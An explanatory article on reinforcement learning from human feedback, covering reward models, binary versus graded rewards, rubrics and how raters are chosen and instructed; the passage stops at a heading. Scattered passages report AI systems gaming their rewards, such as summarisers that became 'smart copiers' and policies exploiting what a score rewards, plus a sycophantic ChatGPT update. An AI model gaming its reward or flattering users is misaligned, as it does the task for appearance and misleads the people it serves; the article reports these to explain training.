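# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for helpfulness and honesty, and whose values the reward model carries

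## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of that behaviour and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to build a second model that predicts what people would choose, then train the first system to behave in ways the second model predicts people would prefer. They use RLHF mainly on language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

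The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as giving an answer that a worried person would find kind. Training therefore has to rely on somebody's judgement. Sensible people may disagree about whether a given answer is kind, so whose judgement the training uses matters a good deal.

### Language models, policies and rewards

A language model takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability. After the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it gives "George" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. To write an answer, the computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore gives every possible answer to a prompt a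 probability, and training changes those probabilities.

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. This makes it good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates the difference by giving two models an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Lambert attributes the basic habit of answering questions to instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the tone and manner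 of the reply to RLHF.

In reinforcement learning generally, a system tries something, receives a number that grades the attempt, and changes so that attempts with high numbers become more likely. The number is called the reward, and the rule the system uses to choose what to do is called its policy. For a language model, an attempt is an answer to a prompt, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains that a language model whose text begins with a fixed prompt is already a policy.

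### Tasks with a checker and tasks without one

For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward. If the prompt asks for 17 times 23, the program checks whether the answer is 391. If the prompt asks for code, the program can run a unit test, which feeds the code an input and compares the output with the correct one. Researchers call these rewards verifiable, and a computer can compute millions of them for little money.

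A program could confirm that a letter of condolence has no spelling mistakes, mentions the dead man by name and fits on a page, but a letter that passes all these checks can still leave his widow feeling that a stranger filled in a form. Its quality depends on how she takes it, so only a reader can test it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, similarly distinguish between code, which passes or fails its tests, and summaries, whose quality varies by degree. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect human judgement to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize".

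Writing a rough formula in place of the missing reward tends to go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer could write a simple formula based on the robot's sensors, but the robot might then score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. A person could grade every attempt instead, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is far too much to grade. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of the system's interactions and fitted a reward model to those judgements. For a language model, a reward model is a second model, trained on human judgements, that assigns a single score to any prompt and answer. It is used to score the answers that people have not judged.

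### Helpful, honest and harmless

People who judge answers need some idea of what to look for. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed three words, and defined each for an assistant that serves some group of people:

- Helpful: the assistant always tries to act in those people's best interests.
- Honest: it always tries to give them accurate information and to avoid deceiving them.
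- Harmless: it always tries to avoid doing anything that harms them.

The fuller definitions of helpfulness and honesty are more demanding than the words suggest. Helpfulness includes asking for missing details and steering people away from a bad plan, such as building a website in assembly language. Honesty includes calibration, meaning that 80% of the claims the assistant makes with 80% confidence should be true. It also covers what the assistant says about itself, so a model that cannot book a flight should not imply that it can.

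Askell and colleagues concede that all three criteria are "at least somewhat subjective", and that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for the definitions they use. The definitions also don't specify who "those people" are. They could be the users, the developer or humanity at large, and the paper lists the choice among its open questions. Askell and colleagues think it very likely that no assistant can be fully aligned with two people at once, because any two people will always want some things that conflict. An extreme example is a man who asks for help with a bomb and the person he means to use it on.

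Ouyang, Wu and colleagues borrowed the terms "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), but slightly changed the meaning of "helpful". By their definition, a helpful model helps the user solve the task at hand. This is easier to judge than whether the model serves the user's best interests, and the two can conflict. For example, a student might want an essay by midnight that a good tutor might decline to write for him.

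### The four steps

The process starts with a model that can already follow requests, usually because it has been instruction-tuned. One of Lambert's example prompts comes from someone who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking.

First, raters compare answers. A rater is a person, often a contractor, who judges a model's answers for training. The model writes two replies to the presenter. One tells him that he will be fine and should practise his slides, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests practising once, deciding which one or two points matter most, and resting. A rater reads both and picks the one she thinks is better, say the second. Her choice is called a comparison. In the simplest form of the method, the training data records only which reply she chose, not her reasons or how close the choice was. Bai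 and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they felt, but used the marks only to discard the weakest preferences.

Another rater might well have picked the blunt reply, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. The rater is also not the user with the presentation. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters were not the users who had submitted the prompts, and so could misread what a user wanted.

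The second step is to train a reward model on the comparisons. Developers usually take a copy of a language model, which already handles English, and replace its last layer so that it outputs a single score instead of token probabilities. They then adjust it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. (The Bradley-Terry model links the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers the first answer.) After enough comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no rater has read. For example, it might give a gentle reply to a nervous job applicant 1.4 and a curt one 0.2. It is less clear which qualities the scores reflect, because a single choice doesn't show the rater's reason. The rater who preferred the second reply to the presenter may have liked its sympathy, its practical advice or just its length.

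In the third step, the language model (the policy) trains against the reward model. The policy writes a reply to the presenter, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts, about 31,000 in Ouyang and colleagues' work, and needs no further human judgements. A penalty for straying too far from the reference model, a copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, discourages strange text that happens to score well. By the end, without anyone having written a rule for it, the policy is much more likely to open its reply to the presenter with some sympathy.

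In the fourth step, raters compare answers from the newly trained policy, developers refit the reward model, and training resumes. This is needed because the new policy produces text unlike anything the raters have compared, so the reward model's scores for it are extrapolations. For example, the policy might begin every reply to a nervous person with three sentences of comfort before any advice, and the reward model might score these replies highly because raters never compared one with a better reply. Bai and colleagues repeated this step roughly every week for about five weeks. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

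In early experiments, how much it helped to collect new comparisons during training depended on the task. In a test with simulated judgements, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start and trained a program to play the video game Pong on them. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the volleys never ended. Ziegler and colleagues trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts, one with new comparisons collected during training and the other with only comparisons of the original model's summaries. Raters preferred the first policy 71% of the time. New comparisons made almost no difference when the task was to continue a passage from a book in a given style.

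### From simulated robots to assistants

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. With 700 of these choices, the simulated robots nearly matched robots that had learned from the true reward, though the Atari games proved harder. It is unclear how anyone would write a formula for a good backflip, but a simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

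Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages in a vividly descriptive style, using 5,000 judgements in which raters chose the best of four continuations. Raters preferred the results to the original model's 86% of the time. They also trained models to summarise, using 60,000 judgements, but these models learned what the raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers intended. The models became what the paper called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some raters also seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

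For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues again worked with Reddit posts, using larger models and collaborating much more closely with their raters. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the summary from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the one written by the post's author. The figure was 43% for a model ten times that size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their preference rate by only about five points.

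In 2022, researchers used RLHF to train assistants. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same steps to the varied requests that OpenAI's customers typed in, such as for short stories, rewrites or ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, 85% of the time. Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's assistant the same year. ChatGPT came out late that year, and Lambert credits RLHF with making its success possible.

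RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it after instruction tuning and before a newer round of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Developers also combine different sources of reward within a single round. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company weighs whether ChatGPT's answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and the weight on each shape the model's behaviour after training.

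## Why judged qualities need a graded score

Some of the signals that OpenAI combines can be a plain yes or no, such as whether an answer is correct. Others come in degrees, such as how much users like the answer. Anyone who sets up reinforcement learning for a new task has to decide which kind of reward the task needs. A graded score can rank two answers that would both pass a yes-or-no test.

For condolence letters, a binary verdict helps while some of the policy's letters are bad. Once the policy writes an acceptable letter every time, every letter passes, and the reward no longer separates a decent letter from a moving one. Most qualities that only a reader can judge have this problem, because an acceptable answer can nearly always be improved, unlike a correct answer to 17 times 23.

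### Labels, scores and approval

None of this means that raters have to give marks out of ten. Suppose a hundred people read a condolence letter, and each says whether they would be glad to receive it. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- The label is one person's answer, yes or no.
- The share of approval is the proportion of people who say yes, perhaps 70%.
- The score is the number that a reward model gives the letter, perhaps 1.4.

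Training needs a graded reward, but a developer can build one from yes-or-no labels. If 70 of 100 readers say yes to one letter and 40 say yes to another, the shares of approval rank the first letter higher. Not every letter needs a hundred readers, though. A developer can collect one label for each of several thousand letters and fit a reward model that predicts the probability of a yes, as in logistic regression. If readers said yes to about 70% of the letters that resemble a given one, the best prediction for that letter is about 0.7. Comparisons between letters work in a similar way.

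Binary labels also have practical advantages. People use rating scales differently, so one rater's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no labels partly for that reason. Users produce such labels in huge numbers, and their thumbs-up clicks fed into a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

The share of people who approve of a response doesn't show how strongly they approve. If 95 out of 100 people find a bland condolence letter acceptable, while 60 love a letter that jokes about the dead man's terrible driving and 40 find it tasteless, a reward model trained on yes-or-no labels will score the bland letter higher. A developer may well want that for condolence letters, but it would be a pity for wedding speeches.

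When most methods still relied on comparisons, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave evidence that binary labels can be enough. It split each comparison into two labels, marking the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable, and trained language models on the labels alone. At sizes from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, these models matched or beat models trained on the intact comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. KTO skips it too, but its formula still implies a graded reward, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write a given answer. If training doubles the probability of an answer, its implied reward is log 2, or about 0.69. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a small yes-or-no classifier, KTO's formula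 reduces to a variant of logistic regression. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) later applied the approach to language models that fill in a whole passage gradually instead of writing from left to right.

### What training does with the score

Ties do so much damage because of the way many training algorithms use the reward. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

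advantage = (answer's score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the update.

Suppose the policy writes four acceptable letters to a widow. Letter A recalls the afternoon when her husband taught the writer to prune roses. Letter B is warm but could be about anyone. Letter C is correct but stiff, and letter D reads like a form.

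| Letter | Binary verdict | Verdict minus mean | Graded score | Score minus mean | Advantage from graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2.1 | +1.2 | +1.33 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | +0.5 | +0.55 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.66 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.22 |

With binary verdicts, every score equals the mean of 1, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Graded scores have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.90, so training makes the letter about the roses more likely and the form letter less likely.

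When all the verdicts agree, the standard deviation is also zero, so dividing by it is undefined. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) set the result to zero in that case. They also take the mean over a whole batch, which can include answers to other prompts. Even then, if some of those other answers fail, all four letters score above the mean by the same amount, so training reinforces the form letter as strongly as the one about the roses.

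If a maths problem is so hard that all the policy's attempts fail, every verdict is 0 and again the policy doesn't change. Binary verdicts are most useful when some attempts pass and others fail. If letters C and D had failed, the verdicts would have been 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1, which is a useful but coarse signal. Verdicts that vary from rater to rater can also carry graded information. If a different person judged every letter, letters in A's style would pass more often than letters in D's, and over many rounds training would favour them. But this would take many more letters than training with a score that already averages over people.

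Dividing by the standard deviation gives graded scores a weakness. Suppose a reward model scores the four letters almost identically, at 0.912, 0.905, 0.894 and 0.889. The mean is again 0.9, and every difference from it is a hundredth of what it was before. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. The policy gets an equally strong update whether the scores reflect a large difference in quality or a trace of noise. A graded score therefore always produces a ranking, but it is useful only if the ranking tracks quality.

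### Experiments with reference answers

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether graded scores help in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They first measured how well the checkers did on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to verify. One strict checker accepted almost no wrong answers but only 10% of the correct ones. A better checker accepted no wrong answers and 68% of the correct ones. A reward model for maths, with a low pass mark, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

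Their method, HERO, groups the policy's solutions by the checker's verdict, then uses the reward model's scores to spread out the solutions within each group, inside narrow limits. With a limit of 0.1, wrong solutions get between −0.1 and 0.1 and correct ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so a wrong solution can never outscore a correct one, even if the reward model prefers it. If all four letters to the widow had passed a checker, HERO would have turned their graded scores into 1.10, 1.04, 0.94 and 0.90. HERO also gives up to double weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary a lot.

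Tao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 problems whose answers are easy to check. On two sets of hard-to-check problems, it scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. When they trained it on 2,000 hard-to-check problems instead, the scores fell to 56.5, 54.2 and 53.7, and HERO's lead over the next-best method shrank from 9.2 points to 2.3. This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes to use HERO further from mathematics. With a weaker starting model, however, HERO's lead was larger after training on the hard-to-check problems (3.7 points) than on the easy-to-check ones (2.3 points).

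In a further test, Tao and colleagues gave graded scores only to the wrong solutions and gave all the correct ones the same score. This raised the result on hard-to-check problems from 62.2 to 68.4, and they concluded that grading wrong solutions matters more than grading correct ones. But the four acceptable letters are more like correct solutions, so most of HERO's benefit came from a situation unlike that of the letters.

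Su and colleagues went beyond mathematics, to exam questions in law, economics, psychology, medicine and dozens of other subjects. They removed the wrong options from multiple-choice questions, so that the policy had to write its own answer, and a second language model (the verifier) compared that answer with the one an expert had written. For the binary reward, the verifier gave a 1 or a 0. For the soft reward, training used the probability that the verifier attached to a 1. These are the percentages of questions that the trained policies got right, with a verifier of 7 billion parameters and three different reinforcement learning algorithms:

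| Algorithm | Exam subjects, binary | Exam subjects, soft | School maths, binary | School maths, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3 | 31.2 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1 | 29.0 | 62.0 | 61.3 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 30.0 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

Soft rewards improved results on the exam subjects with two of the algorithms, but did not help in maths. With a larger verifier and REINFORCE++, they lowered the result on the exam subjects from 30.3 to 28.8. Su and colleagues suggest that soft rewards help where there is good reason for the verifier's confidence to be low, and that in maths its confidence is nearly always high.

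They also tried a cruder graded score, the word overlap between the policy's answer and the reference answer. Training on this score with REINFORCE gave a maths result of 41.7, compared with 57.2 for a simple yes-or-no rule. Word overlap penalises a correct answer for using extra words, so the score was graded but didn't rank answers by quality.

The gains of a few points might not carry over at all to a task like writing a condolence letter, because every task in both studies has a reference answer. Even Tao and colleagues' hard-to-check problems have known solutions, and GPT-4o decided whether the policy's answers matched them. Su and colleagues' exam questions cover subjects such as psychology, but each answer is still right or wrong. Their soft reward of 0.7 means that the verifier estimates a 70% chance that the answer matches the expert's, whereas a letter's score should reflect how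 good the letter is. The arithmetic of ties still applies to any task, because it doesn't depend on what the scores measure.

### A binary reward for creative writing

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained on subjective tasks, and their results favour a binary reward. They applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to open-ended tasks by turning the tasks into multiple-choice questions. The policy receives a prompt and two existing answers, reasons about them and picks the one it judges better. A program gives it 1 if its pick matches the preferred answer in an existing dataset of comparisons, and 0 otherwise.

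This avoids ties by changing the task. The policy earns its reward by judging letters, and some of its attempts are right and others wrong, so the verdicts differ. Zhang and colleagues also dropped questions that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. They hoped that a model that learns to judge writing would also write better.

Their best model averaged 40.76 across seven benchmarks, compared with 37.47 for the same starting model after ordinary training with a reward model. On a creative writing benchmark, the scores were 75.65 and 69.52. Nearly half of the gain in the average came from one benchmark of chat answers, AlpacaEval 2.0, and language models did most of the judging. The average gain was 2.30 points for a smaller model and only 0.50 for a model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The latter also did slightly worse on the creative writing benchmark than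 its counterpart with ordinary training.

When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the multiple-choice reward, the policy's answers became very short, presumably because a policy that only has to write "A" or "B" gets no reward for writing at length. They fixed this by adding some ordinary training on a reward model's graded score, with a weight of 0.1. The multiple-choice reward also depends on judgment, because a program can verify that the policy picked the preferred answer only after some person or model has compared the answers and chosen the one it likes better.

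### Against a single unexplained number

A stronger objection to graded scores is that a single number doesn't show which qualities earned it. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also object that scores can't be compared across prompts, because −14.5 might be good for one prompt and terrible for another. That hardly matters for training with group-relative advantages, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Not knowing which qualities earned a score is a more serious problem, because a policy will exploit whatever the score rewards and its developers would want to know which qualities those are.

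Wang and colleagues address this by splitting feedback into named principles, each with a yes-or-no answer. They took a dataset of short comments by more than 7,000 people on about 40,000 pairs of responses, and used a language model to extract principles from the comments, such as "clarity: yes" or "includes inline comments: no". Then they trained a reward model to predict yes or no for any prompt, response and principle.

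The labels are binary, but the reward is graded. It is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". A 0.9 probability of "yes" gives a reward of about 2.2, while a 0.6 probability gives about 0.4. Two letters that both count as clear can therefore get different rewards for clarity.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model (the ordinary kind, fitted to comparisons) on the same prompts and answers. They measured how often each model scored the better of two answers higher. On RM-Bench, which covers chat, maths, code and safety, the model with principles got 83.6% and the Bradley-Terry model got 78.5%. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, the figures were 76.3% and 68.9%.

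Part of this lead comes from Wang and colleagues telling their model which principle to apply to each category of test question, an instruction that a Bradley-Terry model cannot take. When they gave their model the same principle for every question, accuracy of information, it scored 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. It was still ahead, but by only 2 points on JudgeBench.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy against each kind of reward model. On Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the starting model scored 44.0. Its score rose to 55.6 when trained with the principle-based reward model and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model. But this experiment used a version of the principle-based model that reasons step by step before it answers, while the Bradley-Terry model answers at once, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the principles. The reasoning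 version also did worse than the Bradley-Terry model, 83.8% to 89.5%, on a test of whether reward models can follow principles for judged qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason on maths and code give too much weight to correctness.

Another limitation of the data is that Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if everyone else who had commented on the same answer had raised something similar. They did this to remove one-off opinions, and it cut about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. If one reader in three noticed that a letter's cheerful talk of "moving on" would hurt a recent widow, and the other two mentioned only its length and grammar, this filter would remove the first reader's point from the training data.

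### Rubrics, or many small verdicts

A rubric extends this idea to a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science. They gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls that the response should avoid 0.9. In the simplest version, a language model judges whether the response satisfies each item, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. A rubric with a single item, such as whether the final answer matches the known one, is an ordinary verifiable reward.

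A short rubric for the letter to the widow might look like this:

- It mentions her husband by name (essential, 1.0).
- It recalls something particular about him (important, 0.7).
- It offers some specific help (optional, 0.3).
- It avoids telling her how she ought to feel (pitfall, 0.9).

The weights add up to 2.9. A letter that does everything except offer help scores 2.6 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.90. A letter that does everything except recall something particular scores 2.2 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.76. Both letters are acceptable, but the first ranks higher under the rubric.

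Adding up many yes-or-no items produces a graded score. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its title, since "dense" in reinforcement learning usually describes rewards that give frequent or finely graded feedback. A rubric also lets anyone see which items a letter satisfied and argue with the weights. Someone still had to decide that a particular memory matters more than an offer of help, and a widow with three small children might disagree.

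Training with a rubric also stops once the policy has learned to satisfy all four items every time. Every letter then scores 1, so the advantages are 0, just as they were with a single verdict. A developer can add an item such as "it sounds sincere", but a program can't check that any more easily than it can check whether the letter is good.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the weighted sum was not the best way to use a rubric. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking it for one mark from 1 to 10, which is a single graded score again, though a better-informed one. They evaluated the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that doctors' own rubrics grade. In one experiment, they also varied whether the training had access to reference answers:

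| | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answers | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With reference answers | 31.7% | 35.9% |

Rubrics alone helped about as much as reference answers alone, and using both helped most. Human-written rubrics did about as well as the best machine-written ones, at 34.8%. In a separate comparison, one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. These results are encouraging for medicine, where doctors can list what a good answer should contain. But HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them, and some tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no reference answer.

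### Choosing a reward

The choice between a binary and a graded reward depends on what makes an answer good and on what the current policy can already do. A quick test is to have the policy write about eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts and count how often all the answers to a prompt get the same verdict. If they nearly always do, a binary reward wastes most of the computation.

- If there is a right answer and the policy sometimes finds it, use a checker's binary verdict. It is cheap and hard to fool. The exception is when the model should be able to say that it doesn't know, because a binary verdict rewards guessing.
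- If there is a right answer but the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, keep the checker in charge and use a graded score to separate answers with the same verdict, as HERO does.
- If experts can list what a good answer contains, use a rubric for each prompt, ideally written with a reference answer at hand. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, recommends them alongside checkers too, because a checker that looks only at the final answer will accept bad reasoning.
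- If quality depends on how a reader takes the answer, use a graded score from a reward model. Its training data can be comparisons or yes-or-no labels, as long as there are enough of them. Named principles are worth adding where raters can explain their choices, since they make it easier to find out later what the score rewards.

Many real prompts need more than one kind of scoring. A letter to a widow should get the date of the funeral right, which a program can check. It should also comfort her, and the score for that depends on the people whose judgements trained the reward model.

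## Choosing the raters and telling them what to judge

A developer who collects human judgements has to find raters, tell them what to look for and check their work. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made these choices quite differently. Both pipelines are now out of date, but the teams described them in unusual detail, and developers since then have published little about how they collect judgements. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

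### Who rates

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Some of the requests from OpenAI's customers touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would notice what might upset different groups. They gave applicants four tasks:

- Flag text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent, sexual or political text. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
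- Rank several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- Write answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7.
- Name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on each of the first two tasks and an average mark of 6 on the third. OpenAI used the fourth to get some variety into the team, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. Of the nineteen contractors who later answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

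Bai and colleagues began with experienced American workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. They read those workers' conversations with the model and kept the people who wrote well and varied their subjects, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select anyone for agreeing with the researchers. Adding freelancers from Upwork gave them a regular group of about 30.

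So each assistant learned how to behave mostly from a few dozen people. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept their team to 40 people because it is easier to talk regularly with a small group. But in a group that small, one rater's habits can visibly affect the data.

The two teams also differed in who wrote the prompts. Anthropic's raters judged replies in their own conversations with the model, while OpenAI's mostly judged replies to prompts other people had written. A rater knows what she meant by her own question, but she may also enjoy being flattered in the reply. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompts and judge the replies.

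According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and developers usually reach them through specialised vendors. He describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It might run for six weeks, and the developer should expect to throw away much of the early data while the two sides work out what the instructions mean.

### What the raters are asked

OpenAI's instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and gave examples of each. A helpful answer, for instance, does not assume that "football" means American football. For borderline cases, the instructions told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that raters found confusing.

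Raters at first had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They had to speculate, because harm depends on what somebody later does with the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected group or contains violent content.

Instructions can also work too well. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about what the model doesn't know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the instruction led raters to reward hedging, and that the reward model learned to reward it too.

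Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but the detailed guidance in their appendix suggests that raters had somewhat less freedom. One worked example is a request for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Raters learned that an exact fare is a terrible answer because the model has no way of knowing it, and that the best answer admits this and then offers a rough estimate. The researchers discussed hard cases with their regular raters over Slack, and told all raters that "lying isn't helpful". Even so, raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

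*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a simple driving game to test how much the wording of the question put to raters matters. A vehicle on a grid loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught people these rules, then showed them pairs of short paths to choose between.

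A rater could sensibly choose between two paths by adding up the points each one collects or by judging which one shows better decisions. If one path collects two coins while heading away from the destination, and the other collects none but heads straight for it, the first has more points but the second shows better decisions.

The researchers put a different question to each of three groups:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (the control group)
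- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (to encourage counting points)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (to encourage judging decisions)

Both leading questions moved people's choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect. Each group had nine people. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers tried the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped it would make people weigh both the points collected and the prospects at the end of the path. Instead, its only significant effect was to push people towards judging the decisions.

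Training had a larger effect. The researchers taught ten people to calculate the points and ten others to calculate how far each path fell short of the best possible decisions, and let both groups practise with feedback. Both groups' choices moved clearly towards the method they had learned. When the researchers trained new people the same way and then switched them to a different game, with a spaceship, only the habit of counting points carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation had worn people out, though untrained people already leaned towards judging decisions, which left less room for change. In an experiment with about 40 people per group, displaying one of the two numbers beside each path was enough to shift choices towards that method, even though nobody was told to use the number.

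These were small groups judging paths on a grid, so it would be rash to assume that the same numbers apply to letters or advice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most training of language models uses single answers, for which their two ways of judging largely coincide. But a similar split could arise with the man who is panicking about his presentation. Raters asked "Which reply would make him feel better tonight?" might well choose a different reply from raters asked "Which reply would leave him better prepared tomorrow?" If the question is only "Which reply is better?", each rater has to decide which of those two questions to answer.

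### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by having raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. With about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, that makes at least about 200,000 comparisons. They carry less information than 200,000 independent judgements would, because all the comparisons from one prompt come from the same rater reading the same request.

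A developer can also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale like Anthropic's, which has no middle and so forces a choice. Forcing a choice makes sense if raters mostly mark ties out of laziness, but less so if the answers are equally good, because the reward model then learns from arbitrary choices.

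The other main option is a rating, such as 3 out of 5. According to Lambert, developers usually train on comparisons or rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. A rating can show that both answers are bad, which a comparison can't. If one reply to a widow gets her husband's name wrong and the other gets her own name wrong, a rater can still pick one, and the data will record it as the better reply.

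Bai and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately instead of making one overall choice. For helpfulness, raters asked the model for help and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and picked the worse reply. A reward model trained mainly on one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other, because a reply can be both helpful and harmful, such as one that helps with a bank robbery. If the researchers had asked only "Which is better?", each rater would have settled that conflict privately and in her own way.

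They came to regret having raters pick the worse reply in the harmlessness conversations. Each conversation continued from the reply the rater picked, so these conversations got steadily worse and contained few examples of a good way to respond. They advise others to have raters pick the better reply in both datasets.

### What agreement measures

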